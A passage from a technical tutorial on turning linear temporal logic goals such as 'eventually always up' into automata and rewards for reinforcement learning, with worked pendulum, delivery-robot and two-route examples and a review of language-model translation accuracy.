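which requires a moment in the first 5 seconds from which the pendulum stays up for 10 seconds. Every such stretch contains the whole interval from second 5 to second 10, so a fall anywhere in that interval violates the formula, and by second 15 the answer is always known.

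Requiring the controller to hold the pendulum up for 10 seconds, or 500 steps at 50 steps a second, breaks the tie between the controllers. Once the pendulum is up, the first controller holds it that long on a given attempt with probability 0.95, and the second with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is less than 0.01.

The price is that the formula requires nothing after second 15. It is also as strict about its deadlines as G is about violations, so a pendulum that first rises after 5.1 seconds fails however well it balances afterwards. And the agent now needs a clock, because whether a fall matters depends on when it happens. Adalat and Belardinelli note that an earlier method for deriving rewards from STL, by Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2019), assumes a bounded window to keep the complexity low. Putting G in front, to require a fresh 10-second hold starting within 5 seconds of every moment, brings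 the original difficulty back: under unbounded noise, an unlucky stretch will come sooner or later. (Littman and colleagues' own remedy is to let each operator expire at a random step.)

Another approach is to evaluate formulas on finite runs, since training usually proceeds in episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps. Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) does this. As Greenman, Prasad and colleagues explain in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, G p means that p holds at every remaining step, F p means that p holds at some remaining step, and X p is false at the last step because there is no next one.

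G up and F up keep their usual sense under these rules, but F G up and G F up become the same formula:

- If p holds at the last step, then G p holds there, so F G p is true. If F G p is true, p holds from some step to the end, which includes the last step.
- If p holds at the last step, then F p holds at every step, so G F p is true. If G F p is true, F p holds at the last step, where the only step left is that one.

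Both formulas therefore mean "p at the last step". A pendulum that spins for a whole episode satisfies F G up if it is passing the top at the last step. The same is true of graded versions of the logic such as Adalat and Belardinelli's, in which F takes the highest value over the remaining steps and G the lowest. The value of F G reach_goal over a complete run is the value of reach_goal at its last step. On a finite run, the formula therefore does not require the cart to stay at the goal, although Adalat and Belardinelli describe it as a persistence property.

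A designer can restore some of the lost meaning by requiring a minimum hold at the end. In LTLf, the formula F (G up ∧ X X X true) requires the pendulum to be up from some step to the end, with at least three more steps after that one, so it must be up for at least the last four steps. With 499 X's, it must be up for at least the last 500.

In *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, Bauer and Haslum study another common way to read a finite run, which is to repeat its last state forever and apply ordinary LTL. They show that this reading keeps all the equivalences of LTL. LTLf loses some, such as the one between ¬X p and X ¬p, which differ at the last step. But the two readings agree on F G up, so repeating the last state has the same weakness, and a pendulum that is still spinning satisfies the formula if the run ends while it is at the top.

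### How people misread the formulas

Trained people often make mistakes with formulas this short. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) gave small exercises about coloured lights and a toy locomotive to students in a logic course and to 29 researchers who already knew some LTL. The students got 47% of the English-to-LTL translations wrong in each of two surveys, and the researchers got 28% wrong. Both groups did better at reading formulas, where the students got 23% and 24% wrong in the two surveys and the researchers got 15% wrong.

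The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out a G. In the settle-and-avoid pattern this would be serious, because F G goal ∧ ¬trap forbids the trap only at step 0 but still looks correct.

Some students also misread "eventually always". In four answers, students treated F G Red as true only if the first red state begins the permanent red stretch. On this reading, F G up would mean ¬up U G up, and a swing-up that overshoots once would count as a failure. Four of the researchers' formulas rest on a similar assumption. One of them, F (Red ∧ X G ¬Red), was meant to express that the red light is on in exactly one state, but it allows the light to go on and off many times before it goes off for good.

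Some respondents confused the two nested forms in the later surveys by Greenman and colleagues, which covered either ordinary LTL or finite traces. One question in an ordinary-LTL survey asked for a formula saying that a green light may stay on at first but must then go off for good. Four answers gave G F ¬green, which lets the light turn on and off forever. A correct formula is green U G ¬green. Six other answers used F G green to say that green is on in the final state. That is right in LTLf, but an infinite run has no final state. Attendees of a research symposium on finite-trace logics got 34% of their formulas wrong, and students new to the subject got more than 60% wrong.

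These were small groups answering abstract questions, mostly without software to check their answers, so the exact rates may not apply to engineers at work. The pattern does seem stable, though. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,261 answers from users of an online tutor, of which 23% were wrong. The misconception behind the largest share of the errors again involved a G absent from the formula.

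### Language models as translators

A designer could instead describe the task in English and have a language model write the formula. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, tested five models on 5,900 English sentences, each paired with a formula, and counted an answer as correct if it was logically equivalent to the paired formula. Without examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 got 67.7% right and GPT-5.5 got 62.8%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, and the size of the formula's automaton predicted failure much better than the length of the English sentence.

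These figures probably understate how well the models would do on a formula like F G up. Bayat and colleagues generated their formulas at random, with temporal operators nested up to nine deep, and few control tasks need such deep nesting. The English sentences were also part of the difficulty. When people reviewed the sentences that every model had failed on, they ended up rewriting 29% of all the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about nine points. Such sentences can be ambiguous. One example in the prompt translates "If prop_1 holds, then from that point on prop_2 must always hold" as prop_1 → G prop_2, which applies only if prop_1 holds at the first step, but many readers would expect G (prop_1 → G prop_2).

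Concrete tasks are harder because the model must also connect ordinary words to the right propositions. On instructions for a two-wheeled vehicle moving among coloured regions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48%. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) reports that earlier methods also became much less accurate when they had to make this connection. Models also make errors when the English leaves time words implicit. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), the older model GPT-4o translated 49 of 112 aerospace requirements correctly. One incorrect formula required a navigation system to produce its output immediately on entering a mode, when it was only required to do so eventually.

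Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) are more optimistic in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*. They ran six general-purpose models five times each on 15 real software requirements, judged the results by hand, and concluded that the models are becoming useful assistants for people who formalize requirements. A person still has to catch the errors, and automatic sanity checks give only limited help. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) built a translator that checks whether each formula is satisfiable and non-trivial, meaning that some runs satisfy it and some do not. Although 86% of its outputs passed, only 28% were equivalent to the reference formula. Such a check would not catch a mix-up between F G up and G F up, because both formulas would pass.

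Bayat and colleagues add a safeguard that targets meaning: their system turns the formula back into English by fixed rules and asks the user to confirm it before building a controller. When the translation was right and their software could handle the formula, it found a workable controller in 97% of cases, and all of those controllers met the specification. (The software requires a deterministic Büchi automaton, a type of machine that does not exist for F G p, so these successes do not include swing-up tasks.)

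Concrete runs are a stronger test than a paraphrase, since a reader who confuses "eventually always" with "always eventually" may confuse them in English as well. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* supplies runs that satisfy each requirement and runs that violate it, and scores translations against them. For the pendulum, four runs are enough to expose every wrong formula in the table near the start of this section:

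1. The pendulum hangs forever.
2. It passes through the top once and then hangs forever.
3. It spins forever.
4. It overshoots the top twice and then balances forever.

Of the four runs, only the fourth satisfies F G up. Each of the five alternatives misclassifies at least one run.

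## Turning the formula into an automaton

The best action can depend on what has already happened in the run, as in the example of the robot with the parcel. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, note that a policy based on the entire history is hard to learn. Most methods instead give the agent the current state of an automaton for the formula, which serves as a small memory of its progress.

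G p and F G p are simple enough that an agent in a finite MDP can act optimally without this memory, but the designer still needs it to judge whether a run satisfies the formula. When the delivery robot is on the path, it may still be able to satisfy G p, or it may have already violated G p by slipping into the mud earlier. A reward that depends only on the robot's position would be the same in both cases.

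### The automaton for G p

An automaton has a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state. It reads the labels of a run one at a time and changes state according to a fixed rule. If the rule allows exactly one next state for each state and label, the automaton is deterministic.

An ordinary finite automaton accepts or rejects a sequence according to the state it stops in, but an agent's run never stops. Büchi automata, which J. Richard Büchi introduced in 1962, work on infinite sequences. The designer marks some states as accepting, and the automaton accepts a sequence if it visits accepting states infinitely often.

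For G p, two states are enough:

| Current state | Next state if p holds | Next state if p fails |
|---|---|---|
| good (initial, accepting) | good | trap |
| trap | trap | trap |

If the automaton reads the labels of path, path, and mud in that order, it stays in "good" for the first two and moves to "trap" on the third. It never leaves "trap", whatever the robot does next, so it visits "good" only finitely often and rejects the run. If p holds at every step, the automaton stays in "good" forever and accepts the run.

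An obvious first attempt at F G p is an automaton that remembers only whether p held at the latest step:

| Current state | Next state if p holds | Next state if p fails |
|---|---|---|
| up | up | down |
| down | up | down |

If "up" is the accepting state, this automaton accepts every run that satisfies G F p, meaning that p holds infinitely often. This includes runs in which the pendulum spins forever.

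### Why no deterministic Büchi automaton recognises F G p

A more elaborate deterministic automaton would not help. Suppose that some deterministic Büchi automaton D accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy F G p.

1. Feed D a sequence in which p always holds. D has to accept it, so D visits an accepting state after some number n₁ of labels.
2. Keep those n₁ labels, insert one failure of p, and let p hold forever afterwards. The new sequence still satisfies F G p, so D visits an accepting state again, some number n₂ of labels after the failure.
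3. Insert another failure at that point, let p hold forever afterwards, and continue in the same way.

Repeating this forever produces an infinite sequence with n₁ steps of p, a failure, n₂ steps of p, a failure, and so on. D visits an accepting state at the end of every block of p's, so it accepts the sequence. But p fails infinitely often, so the sequence violates F G p, which contradicts the assumption about D.

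The proof relies on determinism to ensure that D's state after a given prefix does not depend on later labels. Changing those labels therefore leaves the earlier accepting visits in place. The proof also holds if D has infinitely many states, so more memory would not solve the problem.

### Changing the acceptance condition

One solution is to keep the automaton deterministic and change its acceptance condition. The up/down automaton above recognises F G p if it accepts exactly when it visits "down" finitely often. This is called a co-Büchi condition.

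A Rabin condition combines both kinds of requirement. In the 2018 paper that supplied the settle-and-avoid pattern, Hahn and colleagues define it by a list of pairs (B, G), where B and G are sets of transitions. The automaton accepts if, for at least one pair, it takes the transitions in B only finitely often and some transition in G infinitely often. For F G p, one pair is enough, with the moves into "down" in B and the moves into "up" in G. Every LTL formula has a deterministic Rabin automaton, although some formulas need many pairs.

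Rabin automata work well when the designer knows the environment's probabilities and can calculate the best policy, but they suit reinforcement learning less well because their acceptance condition is hard to express as a reward. Shao attributes this difficulty to the condition's two parts, which require a run to visit one set of states infinitely often and another only finitely often.

### The automaton with a jump

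The other option is to keep the Büchi condition and give up a little determinism. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) has two parts. The second part is deterministic and contains all the accepting states, and the automaton can never leave it once it enters. In the version that most reinforcement-learning papers use, the only nondeterministic choice is when to jump from the first part to the second and which state to jump to.

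The LDBA for F G p has three states:

| Current state | Next state if p holds | Next state if p fails | Free move |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting (initial) | waiting | waiting | jump to committed |
| committed (accepting) | committed | trap | none |
| trap | trap | trap | none |

The automaton can wait for any number of steps, whatever the labels are. The jump reads no label and commits the automaton to p holding from then on. After the jump, the automaton behaves exactly like the one for G p, with "committed" in place of "good".

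An LDBA accepts a sequence if at least one way of making the free choices leads to infinitely many accepting visits. In the sequence 0 0 0 1 1 1 …, p fails at steps 0, 1 and 2 and then holds forever. A jump succeeds if it happens just before the automaton reads the label of step 3 or any later step. An earlier jump ends in the trap. On the alternating sequence 1 0 1 0 …, every jump ends in the trap within two labels, and an automaton that never jumps never visits an accepting state. So a successful jump exists exactly when the run has a settling step.

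The impossibility proof does not apply to this automaton. After each inserted failure, the automaton can still accept the new sequence, but only by jumping later than before. The visits to accepting states therefore belong to runs that jump at different times, and no single run contains infinitely many of them.

A failure after the jump leads to a permanent trap. If it led back to "waiting" instead, a spinning pendulum could jump on every pass through the top, visit "committed" infinitely often and be accepted. The designer could safely allow any fixed number of retries, but not an unlimited number.

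*Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic* (Sickert, Esparza and colleagues) shows how to build such an automaton for any LTL formula. The first part tracks what the rest of the run must satisfy. Each jump selects a set of "always" subformulas that are assumed to hold from then on, and the second part checks that they do. F G p contains only one such subformula, G p, so it needs only one kind of jump.

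In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but the automata can still be much smaller than deterministic ones. For two requirements of the form G F a ∨ F G b, joined by "and", Sickert and colleagues' program produced an automaton with 5 states, while two programs that build deterministic Rabin automata produced 13 and 4,385 states. For three such requirements, Sickert and colleagues' program produced 9 states and the first Rabin program produced 198. The second Rabin program ran out of time or memory.

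### Choosing between two jumps

If a formula can be satisfied by settling in any of several ways, its automaton needs several jumps. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with (F G a) ∨ (F G b). From the initial state, one jump leads to a state that is accepting while a holds, and the other to a state that is accepting while b holds. If a and b mean "in the left bay" and "in the right bay", the agent has to choose which bay to settle in as well as when to jump.

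Bozkurt and colleagues turn each jump into an extra action for the agent. When the agent takes it, the automaton changes state and the environment stays the same. The agent can't undo a wrong choice during the episode, because no action leads back to the initial state or across to the other bay's state. A robot that has committed to the left bay gets no credit for settling in the right bay. In the next episode, the automaton starts from its initial state and the agent can choose differently.

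The automaton can therefore fail to accept a run that satisfies the formula. In Bozkurt and colleagues' example, the agent starts in a state where a holds and can move to one where b holds. If it commits to b before moving, the commitment fails because the next label contains only a, even if the agent then moves to the b state and stays there forever. This does not lower the best achievable probability, because another policy makes the same moves but commits after arriving.

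### Jumping without seeing the future

A nondeterministic automaton accepts an infinite run if some series of choices would have worked, and which choices work may depend on the whole run. An agent has to choose using only the past, so with some automata it can fail on runs that the automaton accepts. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, describe an automaton that reads a sequence of a's and b's and must keep guessing the next letter. Every sequence has a correct series of guesses, so the automaton accepts all of them. But if a fair coin picks each letter, an agent guessing in advance has probability 0 of producing an accepting run.

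Hahn and colleagues call an automaton "good for MDPs" if this gap never appears in any finite MDP. The best probability of acceptance for an agent that makes the free choices as it goes then equals the best probability of satisfying the formula. Not every LDBA has this property, but the usual constructions produce ones that do.

Sickert and colleagues' proof for their own construction explains why. In a finite MDP, a run of a finite-memory policy will, with probability 1, eventually enter a set of situations (environment states paired with the policy's memory) that it never leaves, and it will visit each of them infinitely often. If p fails in any of these situations, it will fail infinitely often, so no jump could succeed. Otherwise p will hold forever, so the agent can jump as soon as it enters the set, without guessing about the future. The delivery robot, for example, can wait until it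 is in the bay and then jump.

Sickert and colleagues also prove that if a run would succeed after a jump now, it can still succeed after a later one. But the jump can't be postponed forever. If the robot sits in the bay and never jumps, it satisfies F G p, but the run fails because the automaton never leaves "waiting".

These guarantees concern the best possible choices, but a learner also makes bad ones. A program given the MDP can work backwards from the successful outcomes to find the right jump, but a learner has to try the jumps. Hahn and colleagues warn that learning suffers when an LDBA has many irreversible jumps. They propose "slim" automata, which have at most two possible next states at each step, and their experiments suggest that learning improves when an automaton gives the learner fewer ways to make a mistake or more chances to correct one.

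### The product of the environment and the automaton

To use the automaton, the designer runs it alongside the environment. The result is a larger MDP, the product, whose states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state s and an automaton state q. Write P(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′, L(s) for the label of s, and δ(q, L(s)) for the automaton's next state after it reads that label. In Bozkurt and colleagues' definition, an ordinary action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability

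P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s)), and 0 otherwise.

A jump leads from (s, q) to (s, q′) with probability 1 if the automaton allows a jump from q to q′.

Papers differ on which state's label the automaton reads at each step. Here it reads the label of the state the agent is leaving. In Sickert and colleagues' product, it reads the label of the state the agent is entering, and so never reads the label of the initial state. That version would miss a failure at step 0, which already violates G p, so a designer who uses it has to feed in the first label separately.

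The delivery robot has four environment states and the automaton for F G p has three, so the product has 12 states. Suppose the robot jumps while on the path, moving from (path, waiting) to (path, committed). If it then parks, it reaches (bay, committed) with probability 0.7 and stays there. With probability 0.3 it reaches (ditch, committed), and one step later (ditch, trap). If it rolls instead and slips, it passes through (mud, committed) to (path, trap). It is then back on the path, but in a different product state from (path, waiting), where it can still succeed.

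A policy that looks only at the current state of the product can achieve the highest probability of satisfying the formula. In the original environment, this policy has finite memory. The agent keeps track of the automaton's state, updates it after every step, and chooses its action based on that state and the environment's current state.

### End components

The product reduces the question about an infinite run to a question about where the agent ends up. An end component is a set of states, together with some of the actions available in each, that meets two conditions:

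- The agent cannot leave the set by using those actions, whatever their random outcomes.
- By using those actions, the agent can get from any state in the set to any other.

The bay with the action "wait" is an end component of the robot's environment. The path and the mud with the action "roll" form another. The path alone is not an end component, because rolling may lead to the mud and parking leads to the bay or the ditch.

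Once the agent enters an end component, it can stay there forever and, with probability 1, visit every state in it infinitely often. Under any policy in a finite MDP, the states and actions that a run repeats infinitely often form an end component with probability 1.

A run therefore satisfies F G p exactly when p holds in every state of the end component where it settles. The run visits states outside this component only finitely often, so they can contribute only finitely many failures of p. It visits every state in the component infinitely often, so if p fails in any of them, the run violates F G p.

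The product gives the same answer. An end component is accepting if it contains an accepting state. For F G p, every pair in an accepting end component must have the automaton state "committed", because the automaton cannot return to "waiting" or leave the trap. Every pair must also satisfy p, since one failure would lead to the trap. The highest probability of satisfying the formula is the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component. For the robot this is 0.7, the chance of reaching (bay, committed).

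A program that searches for these components in the original environment should first remove the states where p fails. Otherwise it may miss a suitable component inside a larger unsuitable one. If the robot could drive from the bay or the ditch back to the path, all four states would form one end component, which includes the mud. But the bay alone would still be an end component, and the robot could settle there.

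### The states from which the agent can keep p true

For both formulas, the designer can first find the set W of states from which the agent can keep p true with certainty. The calculation starts with every state where p holds and repeatedly discards states that the agent might be forced to leave:

- W₀ contains every state where p holds.
- Wₖ₊₁ contains every state in Wₖ that has at least one action whose possible next states all lie in Wₖ.

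The calculation stops when a round discards nothing, and W is the set that remains. Each earlier round discards at least one state, so the calculation takes at most one more round than there are states. W is called a fixed point because applying the rule to it again returns the same set.

From any state in W, the agent can always choose an action that is certain to keep it in W, so it can satisfy G p with certainty. A round discards a state only if every action there has some chance of leading to a state where p fails or one that an earlier round discarded. By induction over the rounds, every policy starting from a discarded state has a positive probability of violating p within a limited number of steps.

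For the delivery robot, W₀ contains the path and the bay. The first round discards the path, because rolling may lead to the mud and parking may lead to the ditch. The bay remains, so W contains only the bay. The same calculation works for the fast-moving pendulum from the previous section if the designer divides its angles and speeds into finitely many states. States in which the pendulum is upright but moving too fast to stop are in W₀, but later rounds discard them.

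The best probabilities for both formulas follow from W:

| Formula | Best satisfaction probability |
|---|---|
| G p | the highest probability of reaching W with no failure of p on the way |
| F G p | the highest probability of reaching W |

In both cases the agent stays in W once it arrives. No policy can do better, because with probability 1 a run that satisfies either formula eventually stays in an end component where p always holds, and every such component lies inside W. For the robot that can return from the ditch to the path, the values are again 0.7 for G p and 1 for F G p.

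The calculation uses only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. A learning agent does not know even that at the start. (Shields, which block dangerous actions, rely on the same kind of set.)

### A two-route example

This invented example combines settling with safety. An agent at a fork can take route L or route R, and the requirement is (F G p) ∧ (G ¬c), where c marks an unsafe state.

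| State | What holds there | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | neither p nor c | L | left with probability 0.8, unsafe with probability 0.2 |
| start | neither p nor c | R | right with probability 1 |
| left | p | stay | left with probability 1 |
| right | p | stay | right with probability 0.99, unsafe with probability 0.01 |
| unsafe | c | stay | unsafe with probability 1 |

Shao gives an LDBA for this type of formula. It differs from the automaton for F G p mainly in that the agent also loses if c holds while the automaton is still waiting. The agent should not jump until it has reached "left" or "right", because p is false at the start and jumping there would send the automaton straight to the trap.

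Route L leads to "left" with probability 0.8. There p holds forever and c never does, so the run satisfies the formula. With probability 0.2, the agent enters the unsafe state and violates G ¬c. Route L therefore satisfies the formula with probability 0.8.

Route R always leads to "right", but the agent has to avoid slipping at every later step. The probability that it is still there after n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which shrinks to 0 as n grows. Route R therefore satisfies the formula with probability 0, although the agent stays at "right" for 100 steps on average.

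The fixed-point calculation gives the same result. It starts with the states where p holds and c does not, which are "left" and "right". The first round discards "right" because its only action may lead to the unsafe state. Only "left" remains, and the highest probability of reaching it without entering a state where c holds is 0.8. An agent that picks L with probability x and R otherwise succeeds with probability 0.8x, so always taking L is optimal.

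Over a short period, the comparison comes out the other way. This table shows the probability that the agent has reached a state where p holds and has not yet touched c:

| Steps after leaving the fork | Route L | Route R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 23 | 0.8 | 0.802 |
| 24 | 0.8 | 0.794 |
| 101 | 0.8 | 0.366 |
| 1,001 | 0.8 | 0.00004 |
| forever | 0.8 | 0 |

Route R is ahead for the first 23 steps, so a designer who compares the routes in 20-step trials would choose R, which is certain to fail eventually. Shao uses a grid with a similar problem. Some accepting states are easy to find but lead to a dead end, and the best policy has to pass through a gate that opens the right way only some of the time.

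## Choosing rewards that match the formula

Standard learning algorithms maximise accumulated reward, so the designer has to translate the formula into rewards. These should give the highest value to the policies most likely to satisfy the formula. In the two-route example, they should favour route L, which satisfies (F G p) ∧ (G ¬c) with probability 0.8, over route R, which satisfies it with probability 0.

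### One point for each good step

The obvious reward is 1 for each step on which p holds and 0 for every other step. Count from the first step after the fork. The state "left" is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and the agent reaches it with probability 0.8. On route R, the agent is still at "right" n steps later with probability 0.99ⁿ. The values are therefore

route L: 0.8/(1 − γ)

route R: 1 + 0.99γ + (0.99γ)² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99γ)

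With γ = 0.9, route L is worth 8 and route R is worth 9.17, so the agent wrongly takes R. With γ = 0.99, the values are 80 and 50.25, and the agent correctly takes L. Route L is worth more when 0.8(1 − 0.99γ) > 1 − γ, which simplifies to 0.208γ > 0.2, so the discount factor must exceed 25/26, or about 0.9615.

A discount factor of γ = 0.99 is not always high enough. If route L first passes through 50 extra states in which neither p nor c holds, it still satisfies the formula with probability 0.8, but discounting multiplies its value by 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605.

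| Discount factor | Route L | Route L with a 50-step delay | Route R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 0.04 | 9.17 |
| 0.99 | 80 | 48.4 | 50.25 |
| 0.999 | 800 | 761 | 91 |

The delay raises the threshold to about 0.9904, and a longer delay would raise it further. For any fixed discount factor below 1, a long enough delay makes the agent choose route R.

### Why penalties do not repair this

A natural next step is to subtract some amount r for every step in the unsafe state. In the original example, without the delay, this changes nothing, however large r is. After the fork, the agent is always either in a state where p holds or in the unsafe state, so the discounted numbers of steps of each kind add up to 1/(1 − γ). A route that earned X before now earns

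X − r(1/(1 − γ) − X) = (1 + r)X − r/(1 − γ),

and the route with the larger X still wins. At γ = 0.9 and r = 1, route L earns 6 and route R earns 8.35, so the penalty has doubled the lead of the wrong route.

In other environments a penalty does help, but how large it must be depends on the environment. Littman and colleagues give an example in which the agent must reach a goal without entering a bad state, and has two actions. "Scrape" takes it through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. "Gamble" takes it safely to the goal with probability 1 − q, and otherwise to another bad state, where it stays forever. Scraping always violates the requirement, so gambling is the better choice whenever q is below 1.

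Suppose that the goal pays 1 once, each step in a bad state costs r, and the discount factor is 0.8. An agent stuck in a bad state pays r(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 5r in total. Counting from the step after the choice, the values are

scrape: 0.8 − r

gamble: 0.8(1 − q) − 5qr

Gambling is worth more when r(1 − 5q) > 0.8q. If the slip probability q is 0.1, this means r > 0.16. If q is 0.3, the condition becomes −0.5r > 0.24, which no positive penalty satisfies. Littman and colleagues note that a value of r below −0.48 would satisfy it, but this would reward the agent for bumping into things.

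The reward depends on the expected number of visits to bad states, but the requirement only distinguishes between no visits and at least one. Scraping causes exactly one visit, while gambling causes 5q on average after discounting, which is 1.5 when q = 0.3. A discount factor closer to 1, which helped in the two-route example, makes this mismatch worse. At 0.99, an agent in the bad state accumulates a penalty of 100r, so a penalty can work only if the slip probability is below 0.01.

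Memory solves the problem. Suppose an automaton moves to its trap state at the first bad state, and the goal gives no reward once the automaton is there. Scraping is then worth 0 and gambling is worth 0.8(1 − q), so gambling is better for every q below 1 and no penalty is needed.

### Rewards from a Rabin condition

Sadigh and colleagues derived their rewards from an automaton in this way. They ran the environment alongside a deterministic Rabin automaton. Each pair (B, G) in its acceptance condition, with B for the transitions that must stop and G for those that must recur, gets its own reward function:

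- −R₋ for a transition in B
- +R₊ for a transition in G
- 0 for any other transition

Hahn and colleagues restate the claim behind this method. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for at least one pair, every policy that maximises the reward also satisfies the formula with probability 1, provided the discount factor and the ratio R₋/R₊ are high enough.

The single pair for F G p gives a reward of R₊ when p holds and a penalty of R₋ when it fails. The claim is true for this formula in a finite MDP. When the discount factor is close enough to 1, the long-run reward per step determines which policy is best, and a policy that depends only on the current state averages the full R₊ per step only if p eventually stops failing on almost every run.

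If no policy succeeds with certainty, however, the same reward can favour the wrong policy. Let R₊ = 1 and R₋ = 100, and compare route L with a policy under which p fails on one step in every 100, forever. The second policy never satisfies F G p, but its long-run average reward per step is 0.99 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, compared with 0.8 − 0.2 × 100 = −19.2 for route L.

Hahn and colleagues disprove the general claim with a formula that has two pairs:

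((F G g₀) ∨ (F G g₁)) ∧ (G ¬b)

The environment is a two-by-two grid. The agent starts in one corner, and b holds in the opposite corner. g₀ holds in one of the remaining corners and g₁ in the other. The agent can rest or go, which moves it along its row or column at random, here with equal probability. If it goes once and then rests forever, it satisfies the formula with probability 1.

But each reward function rewards the agent for resting in only one of the two good corners. Suppose the agent learns from the reward for g₀ and lands in the g₁ corner. Resting there gives it no reward, so it goes again, which takes it to the start or the b corner with equal probability. Let x be its probability of reaching the g₀ corner from the start without touching b. Then x = 1/2 + 1/2 × x/2, so x = 2/3. The best policy for this reward therefore satisfies the formula with probability only 2/3, and by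 symmetry so does the best policy for the g₁ reward.

Another of their counterexamples needs only one pair, with B empty. In it, the reward depends on how often good transitions occur, while the formula requires only that they never stop. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) gives a simpler version. A steady action always leads to an accepting state that the agent revisits every second step. A risky action leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent revisits at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. With a reward of 1 for each accepting visit, the steady action is worth 1/(1 − γ²) and the risky one α/(1 − γ). At α = 0.6 and γ = 0.99, these are 50.25 and 60, so the agent accepts an avoidable 40% chance of failure. Raising the discount factor does not help, because the risky action is worth more whenever α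 > 1/(1 + γ), and this threshold falls toward 1/2 as γ approaches 1.

### A small chance of ending the run

Hahn and colleagues' own method starts from a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and adds an end state to the product. At each accepting transition, the agent moves to the end state with a small probability 1 − ζ and stays there. Otherwise, it continues as before. The agent's only reward is 1 for reaching the end state, and there is no discounting.

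A run with k accepting transitions has probability 1 − ζᵏ of reaching the end state. If accepting transitions never stop, this probability rises to 1. If they stop, the agent may still reach the end state, but with probability at most k(1 − ζ), which shrinks to 0 as ζ approaches 1.

In the two-route example, suppose that the agent jumps as soon as it arrives, so that every step at "left" or "right" brings an accepting transition. Route L then earns 0.8. Route R earns

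(1 − ζ)(1 + 0.99ζ + (0.99ζ)² + …) = (1 − ζ)/(1 − 0.99ζ),

which is 0.92 at ζ = 0.9, 0.50 at ζ = 0.99 and 0.09 at ζ = 0.999. Route L wins when ζ is above 25/26, the same threshold as for the simple discounted reward. The difference is that a delay on route L no longer matters, because the agent has no chance of moving to the end state while it is still on its way.

Hahn and colleagues prove that every finite MDP has a threshold for ζ above which the best policy for this reward is also the best for the formula. Any ζ that satisfies (1 − ζ)f < δ is high enough. Here f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions that any policy makes before its run settles into a final end component, and δ is the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policies and the next best. In the example, f is 100 and δ is 0.8, so any ζ above 0.992 works. The true threshold is lower because the bound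 is conservative. A learner doesn't know f or δ at the start.

If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, any ζ strictly between 0 and 1 works in theory, but a learning algorithm may still need a high ζ. Hahn and colleagues tested this with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state and updates the estimate after every step. In their test, the first of two routes had accepting transitions throughout but ended in a component without any, and the second had accepting transitions only at the end. With a low ζ, Q-learning gave both routes the same estimate. The estimate for the first route fell as ζ rose and reached the true value, 0, at ζ = 0.9999.

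When ζ is high, the reward usually arrives very late. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, therefore give a reward of 1 at every accepting transition until the agent reaches the end state. The expected total reward is the probability of reaching the end state divided by 1 − ζ, so the ranking of policies stays the same. They then show that the designer can leave out the end state and "discount whenever you have earned a reward", multiplying all later rewards by ζ after each accepting transition.

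### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues use one discount factor in accepting states and another everywhere else. If B is the set of accepting states in the product, the reward R and the discount Γ are

| State | Reward R(s) | Discount Γ(s) |
|---|---|---|
| in B | 1 − γ_B | γ_B |
| not in B | 0 | γ |

A run s₀, s₁, s₂, … then earns

R(s₀) + Γ(s₀) R(s₁) + Γ(s₀) Γ(s₁) R(s₂) + …

A run that stays in B forever earns (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1, and no run earns more.

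Their main theorem concerns what happens as both discount factors approach 1. The value of a policy approaches the probability that it visits B infinitely often, provided that γ approaches 1 faster than γ_B does:

(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) → 0

For example, the designer could set 1 − γ equal to (1 − γ_B)². To see why the condition matters, suppose that the agent always spends n steps outside B before it returns. The run is accepting, so its value should be close to 1. Starting in B, it is

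(1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γⁿ).

If both discount factors are 0.99 and n is 100, this is only 0.016. Raising γ to 0.99999 brings it to 0.91. A finite product has only finitely many policies that depend on the current state alone, so Bozkurt and colleagues can also show that, above some threshold for γ, the optimal policy maximises the satisfaction probability exactly.

In their experiments they set γ_B to 0.99 and γ to 0.99999. With these values, the two-route example with the 50-step delay gives

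route L: 0.8 × 0.99999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.80

route R: 0.01/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.50

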